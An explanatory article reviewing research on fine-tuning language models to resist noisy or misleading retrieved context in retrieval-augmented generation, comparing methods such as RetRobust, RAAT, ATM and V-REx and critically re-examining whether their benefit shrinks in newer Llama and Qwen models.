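# Does robust training matter less as language models improve? The evidence from noisy retrieved context

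## What robust training is, and three versions of the claim that it matters less

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model and a search system together to answer questions. The search system, or retriever, fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, and software adds them to the model's prompt. This gives the model access to facts that are newer than its training data or too obscure for it to have memorised. The weak point is the search, because a retriever ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and a close match may not contain the answer. Noisy context is prompt text that does not help answer the question or that points to a wrong answer.

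Such text can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model correctly answered Steve Burton when it had no documents, but got the answer wrong when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

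Robust training is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) meant to prevent errors of this kind. Yoran and colleagues' standard is that relevant context should improve the model's performance and irrelevant context should not hurt it. Some specialised methods use a planned mix of good and bad documents in the training examples. Others add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or reward the model for picking out the useful passage. Simple fine-tuning instead uses questions paired with whatever documents the retriever returns.

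In 2025, Ding and colleagues reported that the benefit of the specialised methods shrinks in newer and larger models. Whether they are right depends on what counts as noise and what counts as a benefit.

### One question, five passages

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) uses the question "Who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967?" The first three passages in the table are paraphrased from that paper. The last two are invented to bring the total to five.

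| | Passage | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jimi Hendrix sometimes set fire to his guitar, most notably at Monterey, apparently to upstage Pete Townshend and Keith Moon of The Who | Golden document: contains the answer |
| 2 | Notes to a music programme that ends at Monterey Pop in 1967, with talk of smashing and burning things but no Hendrix | Hard distractor: resembles the question, lacks the answer |
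| 3 | A list of film actors, among them Warren Beatty in 1961 | No use |
| 4 | Opening hours of the aquarium in Monterey | No use |
| 5 | Advice on storing an electric guitar in winter | No use |

The model has to find passage 1 and take the right name from it. That passage also contains two wrong names, Townshend and Moon, so a golden document does not guarantee a right answer. Passage 2 could easily mislead the model because almost everything in it fits the question. Passages 4 and 5 share a word or two with the question, as irrelevant results from a real search often do, and passage 3 shares nothing with it.

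### Kinds of noisy context

How far a passage distracts is a matter of degree, and Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure it. They show a model the question with one irrelevant passage and tell it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is then

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage),

the probability that the model fails to abstain. They also had a language model write distractors of four sorts. One sort stays on a related topic: asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, the model reads the birth date of his eldest son. Another describes a hypothetical setting in which the answer would be different. The remaining two state a wrong answer outright, either in order to deny it or with a warning that it is uncertain.

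A harsher kind is the counterfactual passage, which asserts something false. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, make one by taking a golden document and replacing the answer with a wrong name, as if passage 1 credited Eric Clapton with the fire. When the prompt also holds a true golden document, the two contradict each other. A careful reader can see that passage 2 is no help, but may have no way to tell from the text alone which of two contradictory passages is true. (What Fang and colleagues call "relevant retrieval noise" is the hard distractor. The word "relevant" there refers to the topic only.)

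The term "random document" needs the most care because researchers use it for different things. Ding and colleagues draw theirs from the passages retrieved for the same question, so it is often on topic and could be the hard distractor in the Monterey example. Yoran and colleagues use the top search result for a different question. Yeh and Li also borrow another question's documents, as do Fang and colleagues, who call them irrelevant noise. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does the same with no restriction on topic or answer, so a borrowed passage could be on topic by accident.

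Other researchers choose noise without regard to the question. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) sample uniformly from a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages; one of their prompts puts a question about the Millennium Falcon beside a passage on the version history of Android. They also tried Reddit posts and sentences made of random words. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) use the same definition when they repeat the experiments in *The Powerless Noise*, and *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also draws its random noise from the whole corpus. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark with long distractor documents, explicitly separates topical from random noise.

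The choice of random documents changes results a good deal. Yeh and Li tested Meta's Llama 4 on 82 questions that it could not answer unaided, taken from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It got 64.0% right with one relevant document, 65.1% when three documents from another question were added, and 47.7% when three distractors were added instead. With so few questions, the one-point rise means nothing, but the sixteen-point drop is harder to dismiss. A model that copes with "random documents" may therefore have passed an easy test or a fairly hard one, depending on how they were chosen. The choice also matters in training. Fine-tuning on random hits for the same question is close to simple fine-tuning on the retriever's output, whereas fine-tuning on random Wikipedia pages deliberately trains the model to ignore text.

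### Scoring an answer

Most of these experiments score short answers automatically, using two measures defined in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for overlapping words and equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the model's answer. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and the final figure is the average over all questions.

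Many studies of noise use a looser test and accept any output that contains the reference answer. With "Jimi Hendrix" as the reference, the three measures compare as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model's answer | EM | F1 | Contains the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimi Hendrix. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hendrix | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| The guitarist Jimi Hendrix | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Pete Townshend, not Jimi Hendrix | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
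| Pete Townshend | 0 | 0 | No |

For "Hendrix", precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, which gives 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. None of the measures gets every row right. Exact match rejects two good answers, and the containment test accepts a wrong answer and rejects "Hendrix". Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring also rejects shortened answers, such as "Roosevelt" for "President Roosevelt". *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* fixes this for most of its datasets by allowing either string to contain the other. Yeh and Li used a language model as judge instead of string matching, and it disagreed with a human on one of 50 answers.

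Human answers also lose points for wording. On the *SQuAD* test set, they scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, and the mismatches came mostly from one person including an inessential phrase that another left out. A low exact-match score therefore doesn't prove that noise misled the model. A chat model that replies in whole sentences will score close to zero on exact match even if its answers are correct, and fine-tuning it on short reference answers will then produce a large gain that has little to do with noise.

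### Three claims

"Robust training matters less as models improve" can mean at least three things.

- Untrained robustness rises with capability. A released model, before any fine-tuning for the purpose, loses less to noisy context if it is more capable.
- The gain from fine-tuning falls. The score after fine-tuning, minus the score of the released model, is smaller for a more capable model.
- The extra gain from specialised training falls. The score after specialised robust training, minus the score after simple fine-tuning of the same model, is smaller for a more capable model.

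It is tempting to slide from one to the next. If a new model already copes with noise, surely it has less to learn, and surely elaborate methods have less to add? The last step does not follow. Here are invented scores for an older and a newer model:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, golden document only | 60 | 72 |
| Released model, noisy context | 40 | 64 |
| After simple fine-tuning, noisy context | 60 | 70 |
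| After specialised training, noisy context | 64 | 76 |
| *Loss to noise before fine-tuning* | 20 | 8 |
| *Gain from simple fine-tuning* | 20 | 6 |
| *Gain from specialised training over the released model* | 24 | 12 |
| *Extra gain from specialised training* | 4 | 6 |

The newer model is more robust before fine-tuning, since noise lowers its score by 8 points, compared with 20 for the older model. It also gains less from either kind of fine-tuning. But the extra gain from specialised training rose from 4 points to 6.

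The total gain from specialised training is the gain from simple fine-tuning plus what the special method adds. That is 20 + 4 for the older model and 6 + 6 for the newer one, so the special method's share of the gain has grown from a sixth to a half. An experimenter without a simply fine-tuned version of each model could not know this. They would see only that the gap between the released models and the specially trained ones had halved, from 24 to 12, and might conclude that the special method was becoming obsolete.

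The claims also lead to different decisions. If untrained robustness were high enough, a developer could use the released model without fine-tuning. If only the extra gain had vanished, the specialised methods would be obsolete, but simple fine-tuning might still be well worth doing.

### What "more capable" means

All three claims compare a more capable model with a less capable one. "More capable" can mean that a model belongs to a newer generation, has more parameters, or scores higher on some benchmark. These often go together, but Llama 3 8B, for example, is newer than Llama 2 70B and has about a ninth of its parameters. A trend across generations is no evidence for a trend across sizes, because newer generations also differ in their training data and in how they answer questions.

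Benchmark scores are also an unreliable guide to robustness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven tasks, with and without distracting text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on clean prompts, 77.8, against 72.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With hard distractors added, Gemini fell to 48.0 and gpt-oss-120b to 50.2. Only some of the tasks involve retrieved documents, so the result isn't specifically about RAG, but it shows that a model with a higher clean score can lose more points when noise is added, and can even end up behind.

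### The cost of training and the risk of dropping it

If the specialised methods no longer help much, developers could save a lot of work by dropping them. Fang and colleagues concede that training with noise "demands significant experimentation and tuning", since the wrong type or amount can make a model overfit. Their method needs three noisy versions of every training question and computes four losses for each before it updates the model. A developer may have to repeat such work for every new base model. But Yoran and colleagues needed about 1,000 examples and no more than a few hours per model, so saving effort is a much stronger reason to drop elaborate losses than to stop training on a sensible mix of documents.

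The opposite mistake is to drop robust training when a system still needs it. When a question takes several searches in a row, a model misled at one step carries the error into the next. The noise also changes while models improve. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages returned by stronger retrievers are more distracting than those from weak ones, and that a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, makes the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Irrelevant passages that mislead a good retriever are likely to mislead the language model too. Better retrieval also finds the golden document more often, so answers could improve or worsen overall. But a model that can handle the noise from a 2023 search engine may not be able to handle the noise from a better one.

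## The first robust-training methods and what they gained

Researchers built the first specialised methods in 2023 and 2024, on Llama 2 and other models from that period. The methods' original gains are the baseline for any claim that the benefit has since shrunk. For the simplest method, the extra gain was small from the start.

### Mixing good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues' method, RetRobust, gives the model one passage with each training question. The passage is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result (usually about the tenth) or the top result for a different question. Training uses the ordinary loss, so the model learns to give the right answer whichever passage it gets.

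They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B separately on examples from three datasets. They used 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and 1,539 from 2WikiMQA, whose questions take several searches to answer, such as "Where was the place of death of Isabella Of Bourbon's father?" They also used 1,584 from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require steps that the question doesn't state, such as "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?" A GPT-3 model wrote the intermediate questions and answers for 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA.

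They had also tried to avoid training by using a small model to discard any passage that did not support the answer. On 2WikiMQA, this filter raised one prompted model's score from 17.5 to 32.0 when the passages were random. But it also discarded good passages, which cut the score from 53.1 to 39.0 when the model was given the top results.

The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets. The columns indicate which passage was supplied at test time. The released model's prompt contains worked examples without passages.

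| Llama 2 13B | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 53.0 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned without passages | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuned on top results only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| RetRobust | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

The last two rows compare simple fine-tuning, which uses top results only, with fine-tuning on the special mix. The mix added 0.2 points when the test passage was a top result, 0.4 when it was a low-ranked one and 3.2 when it was random. Simple fine-tuning itself gained between 7 and 9 points in every column. Much of that gain had little to do with noise, since a model trained without passages did nearly as well, and slightly better when the test passage was random.

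RetRobust met its designers' standard that irrelevant text should do no harm. It scored 48.4 with random passages, almost the same as the 48.7 scored by the model fine-tuned and tested without passages. Some of this robustness carried over to new tasks. After training on both 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA, RetRobust beat top-result training by about 5 points on Bamboogle, another multi-step dataset, when the passages were random. It brought no clear benefit on Fermi, a set of estimation problems.

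Yoran and colleagues also tested whether a larger model could do without the training. On Natural Questions with the top retrieved results, RetRobust scored 45.7, and the best prompted version of Llama 2 70B scored 42.4. Training therefore improved the score more than making the model five times larger did. But they did not fine-tune the 70B model, so the comparison doesn't show how much training would have helped it.

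### Training on the worst case

Fang and colleagues thought that a fixed mix was too blunt, because the noise that hurts a model most may change during training. Their method, retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), looks for the worst case at every step:

1. Write four prompts for the same question. One contains a golden document alone. The others add an unrelated document, a hard distractor or a counterfactual passage to it.
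2. Compute the loss on each prompt. This is the average of −log P over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the correct answer, where P is the probability that the model gives to the token.
3. Take the largest of the four losses and add a penalty for the gap between the largest and the smallest:

   L = L_max + w (L_max − L_min)², with w = 0.1.

4. Double L and add the loss of a small classifier that learns to tell from the model's internal state which kind of noise the prompt contains. Then update the model.

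Suppose the four losses are 0.4 for the golden document alone, 0.5 with an unrelated document, 0.9 with a hard distractor and 1.2 with a counterfactual passage. The largest is 1.2 and the gap is 0.8, so

L = 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8² = 1.2 + 0.064 = 1.264.

If the next few updates lower the counterfactual loss to 0.8 and leave the other losses unchanged, the hard distractor becomes the worst case and L = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.925. In practice, RAAT mostly selected counterfactual noise and hard distractors.

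Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000, drawn in equal parts from Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and WebQuestions (short factual questions). They compared RAAT with several other ways of fine-tuning the same model. These are the F1 scores:

| Llama 2 7B | Golden only | With unrelated document | With hard distractor | With counterfactual passage | Average |
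|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned on top two results | 80.0 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| RetRobust | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned on all four prompts, ordinary loss | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| RAAT | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.4 |

RAAT's average is almost 30 points higher than the released model's. Simple fine-tuning on the top two results accounts for 20.9 of those points, training on all four prompts adds 6.7, and the special loss and classifier add the last 2.1. RetRobust shows no extra gain here.

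Even the 6.7 points are hard to attribute to robustness. Training on all four prompts gives the model four examples per question where RetRobust gives it one, and it raised the score by more than 5 points on prompts without noise. But RAAT also reduced the effect of noise. A counterfactual passage lowered the simply fine-tuned model's score by 6.9 points and the RAAT model's by only 0.9.

Removing RAAT's classifier lowered the average by 0.5 points, and removing the gap penalty lowered it by 0.7. With 3,000 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

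### Penalising uneven losses

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, test RAAT alongside a method that they label IRM, for invariant risk minimisation. The formula in their appendix is actually V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed as an alternative to IRM. It treats each retrieval condition as a separate environment with its own average loss, or risk, R, and minimises

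(R₁ + … + Rₘ) + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

the sum of the risks plus β times their variance. With β = 0 this is ordinary training. A large β makes equal risks the main goal.

For the four invented losses above, the sum is 3.0 and the mean 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.1225, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.2025, and their average, the variance, is 0.1025. The total is therefore 3.10 for β = 1 and 4.03 for β = 10.

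The next table shows how fast each formula's total changes with each loss, which matters more than the total itself. Training lowers a loss if its rate is positive and raises it if the rate is negative.

| Prompt | Loss | RAAT | V-REx, β = 1 | V-REx, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden only | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.83 | −0.75 |
| With unrelated document | 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.25 |
| With hard distractor | 0.9 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.75 |
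| With counterfactual passage | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 3.25 |

RAAT trains almost entirely on the hardest prompt, whereas V-REx with a small β trains on all four and gives more weight to the harder ones. With a large β, V-REx can lower its training objective by making the model worse on easy prompts. Krueger and colleagues intend this, because good performance in one environment may depend on a shortcut that fails in others.

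The demonstration of V-REx uses images of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but misleads at test time. Ordinary training scored 17.1% on the test images and V-REx 68.7%. On four standard image benchmarks, however, the two methods scored about the same. None of the paper's experiments involved language models, so there was no earlier language-model result to compare against when V-REx was applied to RAG.

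The mistaken label matters because IRM and V-REx have different objectives. IRM requires the same final linear layer to be the best one in every environment, whereas V-REx pushes the losses toward equality. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM works better than V-REx when some environments are inherently harder, because V-REx does not distinguish a hard environment from one the model has not yet learned. Retrieval may well be such a case, since a prompt without the answer is harder than one with it, and training can equalize their losses only by making the model worse on the easier prompt.

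### Training against fabricated documents

*ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed set of noisy documents with a second language model, the attacker. The attacker writes false documents in the style of the retrieved ones and learns over successive rounds which of them make the correct answer least likely. The generator, which answers the questions, trains on shuffled lists that include these false documents. Its loss penalises wrong answers and any shift in its answer probabilities between the clean list and the attacked one.

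The generator was Llama 2 7B Chat, and each test prompt held five retrieved documents and five fabricated ones. On Natural Questions, exact match rose from 23.6 for the released model to 46.3 after a first stage of fine-tuning without the attacker, then to 54.2 after two rounds of training against it. Those two rounds added only about 2 points each on TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the rounds without the penalty for shifting probabilities, and the best score on Natural Questions was 48.1. Most of the 8-point gain there therefore came from the penalty rather than the fabricated documents. The method is sensitive to the penalty's weight. At two and a half times the usual weight, the score fell to 41.7 after three rounds, lower than before the attacks began.

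RAAT scored 48.1 on the same Natural Questions test, well behind ATM, but was slightly ahead of ATM on TriviaQA. Neither RAAT nor RetRobust had been trained on fabrications like these, so the test favored ATM. When Llama 3 70B wrote the false documents instead, a 13B RetRobust model beat ATM on Natural Questions.

### How far a plain mix goes

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) provide a test of whether these methods are necessary. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, they used only the ordinary loss and varied the share of distracting passages in training. "Implicit" means that the model answers directly, without first judging whether the passage is relevant. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, and Vicuna, a chat model based on the first Llama, at 7B, 13B and 33B. Each of five datasets supplied about 3,000 training questions and 200 test questions.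 They measured recall rather than F1.

Models trained only on golden documents learned to extract answers, but they also learned to rely on whatever passage they were given. On AmbigQA, a cleaned-up version of Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B scored 41.2 with a distracting passage before fine-tuning and 15.9 afterwards. When half of the training questions came with distractors, it scored 43.1. Training on this mix did little harm when the passage was good. Averaged over the five datasets, scores with golden documents changed by −1.8 to +2.6 points, depending on the model. Even a mix with one distractor in five gave most of the benefit.

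The next table uses the paper's full results to compare models by size. It gives the average score over the five datasets when the test passage is a distractor, after all the model's weights have been fine-tuned.

| | Released | Golden only | Half distractors | Gain of half-distractor training over released model | Its advantage over golden-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 23.2 | 19.5 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
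| Vicuna 13B | 28.7 | 22.2 | 40.3 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Vicuna 33B | 38.9 | 26.4 | 45.6 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3 | 21.5 | 37.0 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.9 | 26.8 | 40.9 | 7.0 | 14.1 |

In the Vicuna family, the gain over the released model halves between 7B and 33B, but the advantage of the mix over golden-only training does not shrink. The larger model was better at ignoring distractors before this training, and golden-only training weakened that ability more than it did in the smaller model. Leaving out noisy examples would have hurt the 33B model the most, so the gain over the released model understates how much they matter for it.

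The pattern is not firm. Llama 2 shows no clear trend in either column, and with only 1,000 test questions in all, differences of a point or two mean little. Shen and colleagues also tried LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the advantage over golden-only training was smaller for Vicuna 33B (10.3 points) than for Vicuna 7B (15.2). That drop comes entirely from AmbigQA, where the 33B model scored 53.25 with distractors both as released and after golden-only training, so the fine-tuning had probably hardly changed the model.

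The advantage of 14 to 19 points is much larger than RetRobust's extra gain of 0.2 to 3.2 because the two mixes were compared with different baselines. The larger advantage is over training only on golden documents, where the model never sees a bad passage, while RetRobust's gain is over training on search results, which already contain noise. The test also affects how much golden-only training falls behind. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, it came within about a point of training on search results, but every test prompt included a golden document, so a model that trusted its passages too much could still find the answer in them.

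### The missing comparison

RAAT and ATM used 7B models and RetRobust a 13B one, so Ding and colleagues are slightly off when they write that earlier researchers had applied robust training mainly to models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. They are right, though, that larger models had received little attention. None of the three papers trained its method on two sizes or two generations of the same model. Shen and colleagues did compare sizes, but only up to 33B and with the ordinary loss, and they warned that their conclusions might not hold for newer models. By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that noisy training examples helped models of the Llama 2 era, but almost none on whether the specialised losses would still add anything to a stronger model.

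## Two model generations compared: Llama 2 to Llama 3, and Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5

Ding and colleagues ran the comparison that the earlier papers lacked. They fine-tuned an older and a newer model from each of two families by the same methods. One specialised method had a large advantage on Llama 2 but lost it on Llama 3, while in the Qwen pair there was hardly any advantage even on the older model. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the gains from complex robust training "drop off dramatically" as models become more powerful.

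### The experiment

The Llama pair is Llama 2 7B Chat (July 2023) and Llama 3 8B Instruct (April 2024). The Qwen pair, from Alibaba, is Qwen1.5 7B Chat (February 2024) and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (September 2024). All four models are about the same size, so the comparison is mainly between generations.

The questions come from the datasets Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article. The retriever, Contriever, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages and returned 20 passages per question. At test time, the prompt included the top five. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each dataset, with the same learning rate throughout and at most three passes over the training data.

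They compared the released model with up to eight fine-tuned versions:

- Golden only (the paper's "RALM"): each training question comes with a golden document. Questions with no golden document among the 20 results drop out, so the training set is smaller.
- Golden if available: the same, except that a question without a golden document stays in and gets the top result.
- Top result: the highest-ranked passage, whether or not it contains the answer.
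- Randomly retrieved document: any passage from the question's own results.
- Unrelated document: a passage from another question's results.
- RetRobust, the mix of top, low-ranked and unrelated passages.
- RAAT, the loss that concentrates on the hardest of four prompts. The paper has RAAT results for the Llama models only.
- V-REx (the paper's "IRM"), the loss that penalises unequal performance across retrieval conditions.

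Training on the top result or on a randomly retrieved document is simple fine-tuning, since both use whatever the retriever returns. The last three methods are specialised. Ding and colleagues also count choosing golden documents as sophisticated, which affects how they interpret their results.

Every test prompt contained ordinary search results. The experiment didn't test the models with a golden document alone or with no documents, so it can't show how many points each model lost to noise. Llama 3's released version scored far higher than Llama 2's, but this may be due to more stored knowledge, better reading comprehension or closer adherence to the answer format. The claim that untrained robustness rises with capability therefore needs other evidence. The experiment does provide evidence on the other two claims, about the gain from fine-tuning and the extra gain from specialised training.

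### The headline figure

The paper's opening example is TriviaQA. Among four training strategies, the gap in exact match between the best and the worst fell from 14.65% to 4.36% as the models became more capable. These are relative gaps: the difference between the two scores, divided by the lower one. The first percentage fits Llama 2, which scored 57.61 after RetRobust and 50.25 after training on golden documents where available:

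(57.61 − 50.25) / 50.25 = 14.65%.

Llama 3 scored 60.80 after training on top results and 58.26 after training on golden documents where available. The gap between the two training methods fell from 7.36 points with Llama 2 to 2.54 with Llama 3.

The four strategies exclude RAAT and V-REx, the study's two most elaborate methods. Both scored lower on Llama 3 than any of the four (54.41 for RAAT and 57.15 for V-REx). Including them leaves the Llama 2 gap at 14.65% but raises the Llama 3 gap to 11.74%, so most of the headline drop disappears.

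A better argument for the paper's conclusion is that the best strategy changed from RetRobust on Llama 2 to plain training on top results on Llama 3. The size of the gap does not show which strategy was best.

### The gain from fine-tuning

The following table gives exact match averaged over the four datasets.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
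| Golden only | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Golden if available | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| Randomly retrieved document | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Unrelated document | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| V-REx | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |
| *Best gain over the released model* | 44.5 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 8.3 |

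The gain from fine-tuning is smaller for the newer model in both families. The size of Llama's drop, from 44.5 to 14.4 points, depends on the released Llama 2's average of 2.21, which is too low to measure how well the model copes with noise.

On WebQuestions, the released Llama 2 scored 0.00 by exact match and 13.08 by F1. None of its 278 answers matched a reference answer exactly, but many must have shared words with one. A model that replies in long sentences would produce this pattern. Suppose the reference has two words and the model's answer has 28, including those two. Precision is 2/28 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.13 and exact match is 0. An average F1 of 13 could therefore come from a model that is always right but wordy, or from one that is often wrong, and we can't tell which from these scores alone. The prompt included an instruction to answer in short phrases and three examples,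 which Llama 2 seems not to have followed.

Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest a problem with the format. They tested the same released model on Natural Questions with five fabricated documents in the prompt, and it scored 23.6. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, it scored 1.21 with no fabrications. If Llama 2 had started from 23.6, its best gain on Natural Questions would have been about 19 points, against 14 for Llama 3. This correction is rough because the two tests differ in other ways, but it suggests that the gain declined modestly between the two generations rather than collapsing.

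Answer format probably inflates the newer models' gains too, though by less. Here are the best gains for each dataset, again in exact match:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 54.0 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| Natural Questions | 41.7 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| HotpotQA | 31.1 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 53.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Three of the four models gained 20 points or more on WebQuestions and almost nothing on TriviaQA, even though the kind of noise was the same on every dataset. On WebQuestions, training on top results raised Llama 3's exact match by 27.7 points and its F1 by 19.0. The larger gain in exact match suggests that the model was partly learning how to word its answers. On TriviaQA, several kinds of fine-tuning lowered Llama 3's score, with RAAT reducing it from 58.80 to 54.41.

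The Qwen pair gives cleaner evidence, because both released models could follow the format reasonably well. The best average gain fell from 10.1 to 8.3 points, or from 8.9 to 6.9 by F1, and the gain shrank at least slightly on every dataset. This supports the claim that newer models gain less from fine-tuning, but most developers would still want a gain of 8 points.

### What the specialised methods added

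With randomly retrieved documents as the simple baseline, the average scores give these extra gains for the specialised methods:

| Points above random-document training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | −0.33 | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| RAAT | −0.43 | −3.99 | – | – |
| V-REx | 5.65 | −1.44 | −1.67 | −0.16 |
| *Best of the three* | 5.65 | −0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

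From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the best specialised method went from 5.65 points ahead of simple fine-tuning to half a point behind. From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, it stayed about half a point ahead. Compared with training on top results instead, it went from 5.06 points ahead to 1.33 behind for Llama, a similar drop. For Qwen, its lead over that baseline fell from 0.71 to 0.14, so the benefit may have declined slightly, but all four Qwen figures are below one point, too small to show much of a trend.

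The Qwen models may also be a weak test. After training on randomly retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 scored 1.3 points more than Qwen1.5, while Llama 3 scored 7.2 points more than Llama 2. If the extra gain depends on capability at this task, the two Qwen models are too similar to test that well. Newer models don't always score higher either, since the best Llama 2 version beat the best Qwen2.5 version by more than 5 points.

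The decline in the Llama pair comes from V-REx alone. RetRobust and RAAT were already slightly behind random-document training on Llama 2, so they had no extra gain to lose. RetRobust's result is less surprising given that, in Yoran and colleagues' tests, its clear advantage over training on top results appeared only when the test passage was random, and Ding and colleagues tested only with top results.

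RAAT's result is harder to explain. Fang and colleagues reported that it beat RetRobust by 9 F1 points on Llama 2 7B, but here it scored about a point lower. Their test prompts always included a golden document, as RAAT's training prompts do. Five ordinary search results may not contain the answer, and RAAT's training does not prepare a model for that case. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that RAAT worked on this test for the older generation but stopped working for the newer one.

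#### The V-REx result

V-REx brought Llama 2 to 46.72, almost level with the 46.86 it gave Llama 3. Under every other kind of fine-tuning, Llama 3 led by 3.7 to 7.5 points. Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that the extra loss term teaches a weak model something a strong model already does. They also suggest that the constraint may interfere with a strong model's performance on clean and relevant inputs. That would fit how V-REx works, since it can reduce its penalty by making a model worse on easy prompts.

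The 5.65 points may also come from the training data, because V-REx trains on several retrieval conditions for each question, whereas simple fine-tuning uses one passage. A fair test of the penalty would train on the same conditions with β = 0, which leaves only the ordinary loss. Fang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for RAAT, and the additional prompts explained more of its advantage than the special loss did. Ding and colleagues reported neither such a control for V-REx nor the value of β, so the 5.65 points can't confidently be credited to the penalty.

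In the paper's own results, training Llama 2 on three randomly retrieved documents per question instead of one raised its average from 41.07 to 43.76 with no special loss. That cuts the advantage of V-REx to just under 3 points. The same change lowered Llama 3's score from 48.30 to 47.01. Some of V-REx's benefit for Llama 2 may have come from training on more passages, which would help at test time, when the prompt contains five.

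WebQuestions also has a large influence on the average. It has only 278 test questions but counts for a quarter of the average, as does each of the other three datasets, which have between 7,405 and 8,837 questions each. On Llama 2, V-REx beat random-document training by 11.51 points on WebQuestions, or 32 questions, and by 2.8 to 4.9 points on the other datasets. Without WebQuestions, the average advantage shrinks by a third to 3.7 points, and it still vanishes in Llama 3.

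The Qwen results don't fit the idea that a special loss helps weaker models most. V-REx scored 1.67 points lower than random-document training on Qwen1.5, the older model, but only 0.16 points lower on Qwen2.5.

### The worst-to-best measure

Ding and colleagues summarise each model with one number, the relative distance from the worst strategy to the best:

Δ = (best score − worst score) / worst score.

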